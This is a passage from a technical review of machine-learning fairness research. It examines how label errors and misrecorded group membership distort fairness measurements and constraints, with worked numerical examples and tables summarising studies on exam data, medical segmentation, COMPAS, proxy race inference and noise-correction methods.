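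Judged on exam results, the classifier with no fairness method had the largest gap in acceptance rates. Massaging and the algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues both reduced the gap. Lenders also says that both methods made the classifier less accurate, but this conflicts with an earlier remark that the classifier with no fairness method was the least accurate. Situation testing was more promising, especially with logistic regression. The other in-training method had acceptable accuracy but left a relatively large gap.

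Lenders calls the results of massaging and of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm "window dressing" because the methods passed similar shares of boys and girls but often passed the wrong students. Both methods had looked effective when measured against the biased label.

A rough calculation shows how massaging can have this effect. The biased label passes 324 girls and 248 boys. To equalise these numbers, massaging changes 38 girls from pass to fail and 38 boys from fail to pass. If it chose them at random, about 36 of the girls would have really passed and about 16 of the boys would have really failed, so it would correct 24 errors and create 52. Massaging uses a model to pick borderline cases, so it should do better. But it still leaves both groups with a pass rate of 67%, when the real rates are above 80%, because it does not raise the overall pass rate, which the label errors had lowered.

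In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) obtained a more favourable result from the same dataset. They trained a neural network on biased labels, using a range of fairness methods at several strengths. When they tested it on biased labels, they found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but when they tested it on the exam results, the two increased together. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels tended to do worse on the exam results.

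The trade-off therefore disappeared in this experiment when the researchers used the better label. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) go further and cite Lenders and Calders as disproving the idea that the trade-off is inevitable. One counterexample is enough to disprove that idea, but it does not show how often fairness and accuracy improve together. The true pass rates here were almost equal, so moving towards demographic parity also brought the predicted pass rates closer to the true ones. If the true rates had been far apart, full parity would have required some wrong decisions.

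The high pass rate also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. A classifier that passed every student would be right 83% of the time and would show no gap between groups. Only 67% of students pass under Lenders's biased label, so a fairness method could gain accuracy on the exam results just by making the classifier pass more students.

Lenders, and Defrance and colleagues, used different models, methods and settings, and either study could be the less typical one. Both found that scores on the biased label are a poor guide to which method works. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, found the same problem when they tested a method that models the label errors explicitly. Their method had a better F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, than the standard fairness methods they tested when scored on the exam results, but the standard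 methods wrongly appeared better when scored on the biased labels.

### Tumour outlines drawn by experts and by software

Medical imaging is another source of paired labels, because developers often use software to outline tumours and sometimes also have outlines by experts. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* uses 1,506 breast scans with both kinds of outline. The software's outlines closely matched the experts' only about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for those aged 55 or over.

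The study trained one model on expert outlines and another on the software's. The table shows how much each model's outlines overlapped with the outlines used for scoring, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Younger patients | Older patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 73.0 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Expert | Software | 69.4 | 75.0 | 5.6 |
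| Software | Expert | 68.0 | 74.6 | 6.6 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Scoring it against the software's outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was. In the third row, wrong training labels widened the true gap by 66% and made the model worse for both groups. The study doesn't report a model both trained and scored on the software's outlines, which is the result a developer without expert outlines would see.

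The size of the training effect is uncertain. The significance tests compare age groups within each model, not the gaps of different models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training outlines only for older patients on whom the software had done well. The gap rose from 4.0 to 5.7, which they described as stable, so an increase to 6.6 is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Mixing real and added errors

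*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, published in May 2026, also compares models against better and worse outlines. Much of its label bias is artificial, and the amount differs between datasets.

| Dataset | What is real | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | The original outlines | All the errors: they shrank the outlines for a chosen share of women |
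| PhC-U373 (cells) | A tight and a loose style of outline | The groups, created by tinting some images, and the link between tint and loose outlines |
| IMA++ (skin lesions) | Differences between annotators, and some disparity between skin tones | A stronger link between darker skin and loose outlines |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | One outline per image | Nothing, but there is no better label for comparison |

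In CelebA, the true gap roughly tripled under heavier corruption while the measured gap narrowed slightly, so a developer would have thought that fairness between men and women was improving.

The direction of the errors also matters. When the researchers enlarged the outlines for half of the women instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. Shrinking at the same level gave a measured gap of 11.4 points and a true gap of 5.5, so the measured gap was again too large, although the researchers write that shrinking at this level makes it too small. It became too small only at heavier corruption.

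This study also tested fairness constraints, which the study of breast scans did not. The constraints were training penalties for differences between groups, either in the share of the image that the model marked (demographic parity) or in the true and false positive rates for individual pixels (equalised odds). The table gives the gap in points, measured against the better outlines.

| Dataset | No constraint | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Both |
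|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 50% of women's outlines shrunk | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| PhC-U373 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| IMA++, 50% of darker-skin images reassigned | 19.6 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 13.1 |

As the researchers conclude, the constraints did not close the gap, but they did narrow it in two of the three datasets, the two in which people drew the differing outlines. On CelebA, the constraints increased the gap by at most 0.3 points. The models' overall performance there also hardly changed, so the penalties may have been too weak to have much effect.

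Equalised odds narrowed the gap on IMA++, but average overlap fell from 81.7 to about 80. If that average weights both groups equally, the score fell by almost 5 points for lighter skin, the group that was doing better, and rose by about 1 for darker skin. Most of the narrowing would then come from the drop for lighter skin. The "true" gap on IMA++ is also less certain than the name suggests, because some images in the dataset have several outlines and no single correct one.

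### How good the better label is

A better label can still contain errors that make the estimated gap too large or too small. In the health-care case, patients usually need to see a doctor before anyone records a chronic condition. If Black patients have less access to doctors, their records probably miss more illnesses, and the real disparity may be larger than the study found. In the breast scans, dense tissue can hide the edges of a tumour from radiologists as well as from software, and it is more common in younger women. Some of the 4-point gap could therefore come from errors in the expert outlines rather than in the model's.

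The exam results have different weaknesses. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, call the results fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do, a chance rejected job applicants never get. But a student whose family can pay for a tutor is more likely to pass, and this can't be seen from the exam result. Lenders warns against using the dataset to test whether a method makes up for such inequalities. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that some bias probably remains and that they use "unbiased" as shorthand for "less biased".

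Paired labels are also rare, because collecting the better label is often expensive or impossible. A bank can see whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Some paired datasets have little to do with fair treatment. Adriaensen and colleagues used a corrected version of the CelebA label that records whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Training on the corrected label instead of the original improved the F1 score by about 10%, so the errors in the original label had hurt performance, but a wrong answer would harm few people.

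The school dataset is closer to a real decision, but it is small. Only 67 girls and 82 boys failed the exam, and any comparison of false positive rates depends on those 149 students. If a classifier passed about half of the failing students in each group, chance alone could shift the measured difference by around 16 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide most of the effects of fairness constraints found in other experiments.

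## When the record of group membership is wrong

Lamy and colleagues study errors in the recorded group and assume every outcome label is correct, although researchers often cite their paper on label noise. Unlike wrong labels, wrong group records can distort a finished classifier's measured gap in demographic parity, because some people's decisions then count toward the other group's acceptance rate.

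### How mixing shrinks a gap

Let α be the share of people recorded in group A who truly belong to group B, and β the share of those recorded in group B who truly belong to group A. Suppose that the misplaced people are a random sample of their true group, and that the classifier does not use the recorded group. With r for the true acceptance rate of each group, the measured rates are

measured rate in A = (1 − α)·r(A) + α·r(B)

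measured rate in B = β·r(A) + (1 − β)·r(B)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

The algebra is the same as for wrong labels within one group, but here the factor applies to the gap between the groups. In the first table, the classifier accepts 48% of group A and 23% of group B. If α is 20% and β is 10%, the measured rates are 43% and 25.5%, so the measured gap is 17.5 points instead of 25.

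As long as α + β is less than 1, random errors in group records, unlike label noise, cannot create or reverse a gap. They can hide part of a gap but not all of it, so if the measured gap is exactly zero, the true gap is also zero.

Developers usually allow some tolerance, however, and the errors let the true gap exceed it. If α + β is 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.10, the true gap can be as large as 0.10/0.7, or about 0.143. Multiplying the tolerance by 0.7 corrects for this, since a limit of 0.07 on the measured gap keeps the true gap within 0.10.

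Even without this remedy, the constraint cannot increase the true gap under these assumptions. If the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, it reduces the measured gap, and the true gap falls in proportion. This differs from the lender example, where wrong labels led a constraint to create a gap.

The factor depends on the groups' sizes as well as on how often records are wrong. If 15% of people in each of two equal groups have the wrong group on record, α and β are both 15% and the factor is 0.7. If one group is 10% of the population, with the same error rate, 61% of the people recorded in it belong to the other group. The factor drops to 0.37, and a tolerance of 0.10 allows a true gap of up to 0.27.

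For equal opportunity, the same identity holds among truly positive people, with their own shares α′ and β′. Lamy and colleagues derive α′ from α and the base rates π:

α′ = α·π(B) / [(1 − α)·π(A) + α·π(B)]

The formula for β′ has the same form. With the first table's base rates of 40% and 20%, α = 20% and β = 10% become α′ = 11% and β′ = 18%, so the factor is about 0.71. Tightening the tolerance works only if the labels are also correct, because otherwise it limits only the gap on the recorded labels.

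### Testing the tighter tolerance

Lamy and colleagues tested their remedy on 7,918 COMPAS records, with demographic parity between races as the constraint. They flipped each person's recorded race with a probability of 15%. A data publisher might add such errors deliberately to protect privacy, since they leave some doubt about everyone's race. The researchers then trained classifiers in four ways and measured the gaps using the true race:

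| Training | Gap between true groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct race records | Close to the tolerance | Benchmark |
| Flipped records, no correction | Well above the tolerance | Slightly higher than with the rescaled tolerance |
| Flipped records, cleaned before training | Poorer trade-off with accuracy | Much lower than with the rescaled tolerance |
| Flipped records, rescaled tolerance | Close to the tolerance | Slightly below the benchmark |

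The second experiment used 3,738 records of Black and white law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The researchers flipped 20% of the race records in one group and none in the other. They meant to represent minority students who conceal their race, but they describe the recorded majority as the reliable group. Concealment would make the recorded majority less reliable, because it would add minority students to that group. The correction works in either direction if α and β are correct. Rescaling again gave the best accuracy among the methods that stayed within the tolerance.

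In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. When the researchers supplied a wrong rate for the law school data, rescaling still came close to the benchmark as long as the rate was not far off, but cleaning the records was much more sensitive to errors in the estimate. Each result in the two main experiments is an average over only three random splits of the data.

Heavy noise is a more serious problem. When Lamy and colleagues flipped between 1% and 48% of the sex records in the Adult data, the results moved further from the benchmark as noise increased. With 48% flips and equal groups, the factor is 0.04, so a tolerance of 10 points becomes 0.4 points. That is less than the 1.3 points or so by which chance alone typically shifts the difference in acceptance rates in a sample with 3,000 people in each recorded group.

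The original algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues limits the distance between each group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, rather than the distance between the two groups' rates. With this algorithm, rescaling is exact only if the larger group's recorded share of the population matches its true share. Otherwise, halving the rescaled tolerance is enough to guarantee the intended limit.

### Adjusting a classifier with the wrong groups

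Lamy and colleagues consider only group-blind rules. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a finished classifier separately for each group. The paper assumes that the group records are wrong when the developer calculates the adjustments but correct when the firm applies them. An employer might be in this position if it has poor records of past applicants' groups but can ask new applicants for theirs.

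They prove that the adjustment cannot widen either of the gaps in equalised odds if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and true label, errors in the group record must be unrelated to the classifier's answer. Second, for each true label, the two groups' rates of wrong records must add up to at most 1, with neither equal to 1. After the adjustment, the true gap in the true positive rate is then at most α′ + β′ times the original. The developer sees only a share 1 − α′ − β′ of the gap, so the method can leave the rest in place. If α′ and β′ are both 15%, a gap of 20 points falls to at most 6 points.

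Because the measured gap is smaller, the method also changes fewer decisions. In most of the experiments, the adjusted classifier was therefore at least as accurate as one adjusted with correct group records, but less fair.

A small violation of the first condition can make the adjustment harmful. In Awasthi and colleagues' counterexample, a classifier accepts 65% of the truly positive people in group A, 60% of those in group B, and nobody who is truly negative. Of the truly positive people in group A whom the classifier rejected, 15% are then wrongly recorded as members of group B. They make up about 5% of all truly positive people in group A. Leaving them out of group A raises its measured true positive rate to 69%, and counting them in group B lowers its measured rate to 57%, so the measured gap grows from 5 points to 12. To close this gap, the method withdraws about a sixth of group A's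 acceptances, which lowers that group's actual rate to 54%, 6 points below group B's.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used a survey of 1,885 people about drug use and guessed each person's gender from two personality traits. The guesses were wrong 40% of the time, and the theory predicts only a modest improvement when guesses are this poor. In predictions of amphetamine use, the adjustment reduced the gap in the true positive rate from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in the false positive rate from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false positive gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. It also rose when the researchers used people's actual gender, so they attribute the increase to the small sample.

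They also flipped group records only for people the classifier had misclassified, which violates the first condition. On the Adult data, the true gap then rose sharply even at moderate error rates.

### Ratios and more than two groups

With three or more groups, even random errors in recorded membership can create a gap between groups that are treated equally. Suppose a classifier accepts half of groups A and B and 20% of group C. If a fifth of the people recorded in group B truly belong to group C, group B's measured rate is 44%, which is 6 points below group A's. Multiplying all the measured gaps by a single factor cannot correct this error.

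Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a more general correction in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*. It uses a table that lists, for each true group, the chance that a member is recorded in that group or in each of the others. The algorithm inverts this table to estimate every group's true rates, then applies the fairness constraint to those estimates. It requires every group's records to be right more than half the time, and errors in the table weaken the fairness guarantee roughly in proportion to their size.

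The method can also handle ratios, such as the four-fifths rule, but not by rescaling a tolerance, because the distortion depends on the classifier's acceptance rates. In the earlier example, the ratio between the groups' rates rises from 0.48 to 0.59, but different rates would give a different change. Nobody can calculate the right tolerance before training for the false discovery rate, the share of accepted people who are truly negative, because the mix of groups among accepted people depends on whom the classifier accepts.

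Celis and colleagues compared several methods after recording the wrong sex for 30% of women and 10% of men. The table shows the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means demographic parity.

| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, ratio | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 | 67% | 0.78 |
| Constraint that ignores the errors | 76% | 0.68 | 67% | 0.79 |
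| Awasthi and colleagues | 77% | 0.66 | 66% | 0.83 |
| Lamy and colleagues, tolerance 0.10 | 78% | 0.69 | 64% | 0.85 |
| Lamy and colleagues, tolerance 0.01 | 35% | 0.99 | 55% | 0.98 |
| Celis and colleagues, target ratio 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 | 63% | 0.86 |

Every constrained classifier had a better ratio than the unconstrained one, even when the constraint ignored the errors. The new method's advantage is harder to judge. On Adult, its ratio has a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the constraint that ignores the errors. The new method's accuracy of 76% is also what a classifier would achieve by labeling everyone a low earner. The researchers calculated the ratios from test data in which the sex records were noisy too. Random errors bring a ratio closer to 1, so the true ratios were probably lower.

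They also tested three racial groups in COMPAS. Their method raised the lowest group's ratio from 0.66 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 67% to 55%. The constraint that ignored the errors reached a ratio of 0.86 with 58% accuracy, so on these data the correction gave slightly more parity but slightly lower accuracy.

### Deliberate errors

In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi drop the assumption that errors in the recorded group are random. Their adversary sees all the training data, picks a share η of the records and changes the recorded group in each as it likes, but cannot change labels or features. Konstantinov and Lampert's adversary can change those too, but only in randomly chosen records.

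Their algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a relaxed fairness constraint and accepts enough people in every recorded group. The second requirement is needed because a few false entries can greatly distort the acceptance rate of a group in which hardly anyone is accepted. The algorithm's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier. Its loss of fairness is at most proportional to η/λ, where λ is a lower limit on the share of the population that is both in a given group and accepted by the best fair classifier. They prove that no algorithm can do much better on both counts, and that without such a limit no algorithm can guarantee both accuracy and fairness.

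The constants in the guarantee are large. Suppose a fifth of the population belongs to the smaller group and the best fair classifier accepts half of them, so that λ is 10%. If the target ratio is 0.8 and the adversary changes 1% of the records, then under the main theorem the ratio could still fall from 0.8 to zero. If the adversary changes 0.1% of the records, the ratio could fall by about 0.07.

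The simulations show why random and deliberate errors need different treatment. In one, a nearly perfect classifier already had a ratio of 0.8, the required minimum, so no constraint was needed. The adversary then recorded clearly unqualified members of one group as belonging to the other, changing 5% of the records. The earlier correction for random errors lowered accuracy from 100% to 80% without improving the ratio. The new algorithm and training without any constraint both left accuracy and the ratio almost unchanged.

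On COMPAS, with 3.5% of sex records changed, the unconstrained classifier had a fairness ratio of 0.80 and was right 67% of the time. Under one attack, the new algorithm reached a ratio of 0.92 with 60% accuracy, and the method studied by Awasthi and colleagues reached 0.87 with 65%. Under another attack, the new algorithm reached 0.91 with 61% accuracy, and the other method reached 0.83 with 58%. The researchers measured these ratios with correct group records, so the constraints did improve fairness despite the attacks.

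### Fourteen classifiers compared

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 methods on four datasets covering health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. Two had no fairness constraint, seven assumed the group records were correct, three allowed for errors in them and two did not use group records. The researchers flipped the recorded sex with probabilities from 10% to 90%, repeated each test ten times and measured fairness using the correct sex.

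The three methods designed for wrong records did not consistently beat the others. Two of them were often inaccurate, with or without added errors. Four methods did well throughout: reweighing, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, a method that builds on the work of Lamy and of Awasthi, and a method that uses no group records and gives more weight to regions of the data with many errors.

It is less clear that the successful constraints were robust to the errors. When 50% of the group labels are flipped at random, the recorded groups are random, so a constraint has nothing to correct. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues still had nearly equal odds on average across noise levels, likely in part because its classifier did not use sex. The unconstrained classifiers did use it, and their fairness changed with the noise on three of the four datasets. A better comparison would have included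 an unconstrained classifier without sex as an input.

The fairness measure can also understate unfairness, because Ghosh and colleagues averaged the differences in true positive and false positive rates without removing their signs. If women's true positive rate is 10 points higher than men's and their false positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero, even though the classifier badly violates equalised odds.

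### Guessing race from names and addresses

Developers and regulators often have no group records and have to guess which group each person belongs to. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of this practice, warns that poor guesses can make bias look either smaller or larger. Guesses based on features are especially likely to violate the assumption behind the rescaling identity, because the people they put in the wrong group differ from the rest of their true group.

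For example, suppose the features show that 100 people are certainly in group A, 100 have a 60% chance of being in group A, and 200 are certainly in group B. The best guess puts the first 200 people in group A. If a classifier accepts the 100 people certainly in group A and a random half of the 200 certainly in group B, it accepts 50% of each guessed group. But it accepts 100 of the 160 true members of group A (62.5%) and 100 of the 240 true members of group B (42%), a gap of 21 points. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) also uses a counterexample to prove that parity for the best guess does not ensure parity for the true group.

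Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the problem in a setting where regulators rely on guesses about race. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for credit other than mortgages. Regulators have therefore inferred race from surnames and addresses, including in cases against car lenders, and draft rules in Colorado would apply similar tests to insurers. The method in this study also uses first names. It combines how common each name is among people of each race with where people of that race live, and picks the most likely race.

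The researchers applied it to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. Of the voters the method classed as Black, 74% were Black. It classed 32% of all Black voters as white.

Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the misclassified people had been typical of their race, misclassification would have reduced the measured difference to $1.71. Instead, the difference between the guessed groups was $3.42, twice that amount.

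The likely explanation is that a voter's address affects both the guess and the premium. The method tends to assign people the most common race in their area, so it is more likely to miss Black voters in mostly white areas. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the voters classed as Black have higher premiums than Black voters in general. Xin and colleagues found that the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and remained associated with premiums after adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment. After also adjusting for age and gender, they estimated a premium difference of $2.27 using guessed race and $1.74 using stated race.

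Using guessed race understated the gap for Hispanic voters but overstated it for Black voters. The unadjusted difference between Hispanic and white voters was $3.55 using stated race and $3.32 using guessed race. An insurer that tightened its tolerance according to the identity would have wrongly assumed that the audit understated both gaps.

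## Methods that correct for label errors, and how well they work

In the lender example, a fifth of group B's labels are wrong, and the perfect classifier has a measured true positive rate of 80% and a measured false positive rate of 20% for that group. An auditor who knows that both contamination rates are 20% can use the inverse formulas to recover the true rates, 100% and zero. An auditor who guesses 10% for both gets 87.5% and 12.5%. Group A's true positive rate is 100%, so 12.5 points of the 20-point gap caused by the wrong labels remain. A guess of 25% gives an impossible true positive rate of 110%, so the auditor can tell that the guess is wrong, but a guess that is too low gives rates that are possible and so doesn't reveal the error.

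### Why records do not reveal their own error rates

Suppose the auditor has only the records. Group B's features divide it into two types of applicant, 50 of each. In the first type, 80% have positive records, and in the second, 20% do. The classifier accepts the first type and rejects the second. At least three explanations fit:

| Flip rates (e⁺ = e⁻) | Truly qualified, first type | Truly qualified, second type | Classifier's true positive rate |
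|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

More data would not help, because all three explanations predict the same records. Statisticians call this an *identifiability* problem. In general, if people with certain features have a positive record with probability r, the probability that their true label is positive is (r − e⁻) / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻). Any pair of flip rates that keeps this between zero and one for everyone in the group fits the records. The records therefore show only that e⁻ is at most the lowest value of r in the group and e⁺ is at most one minus the highest.

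An extra assumption can turn these limits into estimates. If a group includes some people who are certain to be truly positive and others who are certain to be truly negative, its flip rates equal the limits. Nobody can tell from the records whether a group contains any such people, whom researchers call "anchor points". The conflicting estimates for COMPAS showed how much the choice of assumption matters.

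Wang and colleagues use an estimator called *confident learning*, which they apply to each group separately:

1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels and note the probability it gives each person of being positive.
2. Average that probability over the recorded positives. This is the threshold for a confident positive. Find the threshold for a confident negative in the same way.
3. Treat everyone who reaches a threshold as truly belonging to that class.
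4. Compare these presumed true labels with the records to estimate the flip rates.

In group B, the threshold for a confident positive is 68%. All 50 applicants of the first type reach it, and ten of them have negative records, so the estimate of e⁺ is 20%. That is correct if the last row of the table describes the true outcomes, but the method also returns 20% in the other two cases. It treats any confident disagreement between prediction and record as a labeling error, so in this example it is right only if the features determine the outcome. In a group whose outcomes are hard to predict, it can count correct records as errors.

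### Correcting the training objective

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to train a classifier with the estimated rates. The first replaces the ordinary loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction, with a *surrogate loss*. Let L(+) be the penalty if the person is truly positive and L(−) the penalty if the person is truly negative. The new penalties are

for a positive record: [(1 − e⁻)·L(+) − e⁺·L(−)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

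for a negative record: [(1 − e⁺)·L(−) − e⁻·L(+)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

With flip rates of 20% and an ordinary penalty of 1 per error, the corrected penalty is 4/3 for disagreeing with a record and −1/3 for agreeing with it. If the classifier accepts the truly qualified members of group B, it agrees with 80% of their records and disagrees with 20%, so the average penalty is 0. If it rejects them, the average penalty is 1. Correct labels would give the same averages, although the algorithm does not identify which records are wrong.

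The second method, *group-weighted peer loss*, needs only the sum of a group's flip rates. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary loss on a person's own record.
2. Pick two other people from the same group at random. Compare the prediction for one with the record of the other, and subtract this loss, multiplied by a constant α.
3. Divide the result by 1 − e⁺ − e⁻ for that group.

The subtraction removes the credit a classifier would get for agreeing with records by chance. Noise shrinks the result, so without the division, a group with noisy labels would have too little influence on training. In group B, the perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the records, and random pairs disagree half the time. With α = 1, the difference is −30 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives −50, the same as with correct labels. The match is exact only if half of each group is truly positive. In practice,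 the researchers tuned α by trial and error, and 0.3 worked best on the Adult data.

Both methods also adjust the fairness constraint, using the paper's faulty lemma. In the lender example, this adjustment lowers the estimate of group B's true positive rate from the measured 80% to 68%, further from the true value, and widens the phantom gap from 20 points to 32. A lender who used the surrogate loss and closed this "corrected" gap would reject 16 of group A's 50 qualified applicants, compared with 10 under the uncorrected constraint.

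### Results with known and estimated flip rates

The experimental results were better than this example suggests. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers under an equalised odds constraint on the noisy datasets described earlier. The table shows the largest difference between groups in the true or false positive rate, measured on the unaltered test labels.

| Dataset | Groups | No correction | Surrogate loss, true flip rates | Surrogate loss, estimated | Peer loss, true flip rates | Peer loss, estimated |
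|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 8.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Arrest | 2 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Arrest | 4 | 12.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Violent | 4 | 7.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| German | 2 | 2.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Law | 2 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Peer loss reduced the violation in all 12 comparisons, and the surrogate loss did so in nine. The clearest success was on the arrest data with four groups, where the surrogate loss with the true flip rates also raised accuracy from 53.7% to 65.7%, close to the 66.0% of a classifier trained on clean labels. With estimated rates, accuracy was only 58.8%, so good estimates matter. The experiments did not test the new loss and the new constraint separately, so they don't show that the constraint helped.

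On the German credit data, the surrogate loss made the fairness violation about four times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset, which has 1,000 records. The heavy noise probably contributed too, because the surrogate loss divides by 1 − e⁺ − e⁻, which is 0.1 for men, whose flip rates were 55% and 35%. The loss is then 6.5 for rejecting a man with a positive record and −5.5 for accepting him, so a few chance errors in the records can outweigh the rest of the data.

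Some of the classifiers may have low violations because they give nearly everyone the same prediction. On the German data, peer loss with the true rates had a violation of exactly zero and an accuracy of 70%, the same accuracy as approving every applicant. On Adult, both methods with estimated rates were 75% to 76% accurate, about the same as labeling everyone a low earner.

Correction can also do harm when there is little to correct. With 10% of women's labels flipped in Adult and men's left alone, the violation was 5.2% with the surrogate loss and 3.9% without it. Wang and colleagues then applied both methods, with estimated rates, to data with no added errors:

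| | Adult, violation | Adult, accuracy | Arrest, violation | Arrest, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5% | 83.8% | 4.5% | 65.5% |
| Surrogate loss | 3.5% | 77.0% | 2.9% | 63.1% |
| Peer loss | 3.8% | 81.2% | 1.9% | 65.0% |

They suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias than the Adult labels, because correction reduced the violation only for the arrest labels. This is weak evidence, since they measured the violation on the same possibly biased labels. Income is hard to predict from census data, and the Adult result probably arose because confident learning mistook some of that unpredictability for labeling errors.

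Wang and colleagues prove that errors in the estimated flip rates distort the training objective only in proportion to their size. They add that these errors shrink as the data grow. That holds only if the estimator's assumptions are true, because when two explanations predict the same records, collecting more records won't show which is right.

### Reweighting towards an assumed truth

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while containing a certain amount of bias. These assumptions let them avoid estimating flip rates. They have in mind a labeler who tries to be accurate but has an unconscious prejudice.

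Under this assumption, weighting the records is enough to undo the bias. For demographic parity, the algorithm trains a classifier and compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. If a group's rate is too low, the algorithm gives more weight to that group's positive records and less to its negative ones. It then retrains and repeats. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the exact weights depend on the unknown true labels, so the algorithm approximates the weights from each record's group and recorded label.

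In Blum and Stangl's example, where the records miss 40% of group B's positives, weighting positive records between 1.5 and 4 times as heavily as negative ones restores the right classifier. The algorithm can stop there because acceptance rates are then equal. However, the same records could be entirely correct, in which case the same weights would make the classifier worse.

Jiang and Nachum compared their method with post-processing and constrained training on five datasets and four fairness measures, and it had the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 combinations. They measured violations on the recorded labels, so the results show that the method enforces parity but not that it recovers the true labels. On the crime data, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. If the method's assumption about label bias held there, some of the predictions counted as errors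 would be correct, but the data are not enough to tell whether it did.

The researchers tested whether their method could correct for label errors on images of handwritten digits, after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Their method was right on 96.2% of test images, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training and 97.9% for training on the true labels. Constrained training reached 94.1%, so a constraint recovered much of the lost accuracy here too. But the researchers gave the methods the true proportion of twos, 10%, and a developer working with arrest or loan records would not know the corresponding proportion.

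They also argue that reweighting is legally safer, because a court might regard training on altered labels as using falsified data, while reweighting leaves every record unchanged.

### Repairing individual labels

Other methods try to find the wrong labels and change them. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested six such methods on nine public datasets. They chose the "protected" group in each dataset arbitrarily and added label errors that favoured it. They then applied each method to the training labels, trained a logistic regression and tested it on the original labels.

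The method that restored the most labels barely improved fairness. It trains several classifiers, finds the records whose labels most of them contradict, and changes the labels with the largest majorities against them. A method based on clusters of similar people reduced unfairness most but made predictions considerably worse. The best balance between fairness and prediction quality came from a hybrid method that changes a label only when two different models agree.

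How well a method restores labels can differ from how well it restores fairness, partly because the score for restored labels gives every label equal weight. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method that changes nothing scores 90%. Fairness depends on whether the remaining errors still favour one group.

The researchers also tried repairing the test labels, as an auditor with no clean data might. The gap in the false positive rate measured on the repaired labels was close to the gap on the original labels, though three of the methods understated it slightly under heavy noise. The same three made the model's predictions look better than they were, probably because they had moved the test labels towards what a model would predict.

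*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adds a fairness goal to the ranking method. The algorithm calculates how many labels would have to change in each group for all groups to have a similar share of positives. It then goes down the ranked list and changes a label only if doing so brings the shares closer together.

They tested it on bank account applications, of which about 1% were fraudulent. They first shuffled the column recording whether an applicant was 50 or older, so that age had no connection with fraud, and then flipped labels in the older group only. The two groups are about equal in size, so flipping 20% of the older group's labels leaves 90% of all labels correct. The table compares the share of correct labels before repair with the share after repair, the latter averaged over 50 settings. "Massaging" is the older method that changes borderline labels to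 equalise the groups.

| Labels flipped in older group | No repair | Original ranking method | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 95% | 77.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| 20% | 90% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |

Fair-OBNC reduced the number of wrong labels by about a fifth. Massaging did no better than leaving the labels alone, and the original method did much worse because it changed about 27% of all labels no matter how few were wrong.

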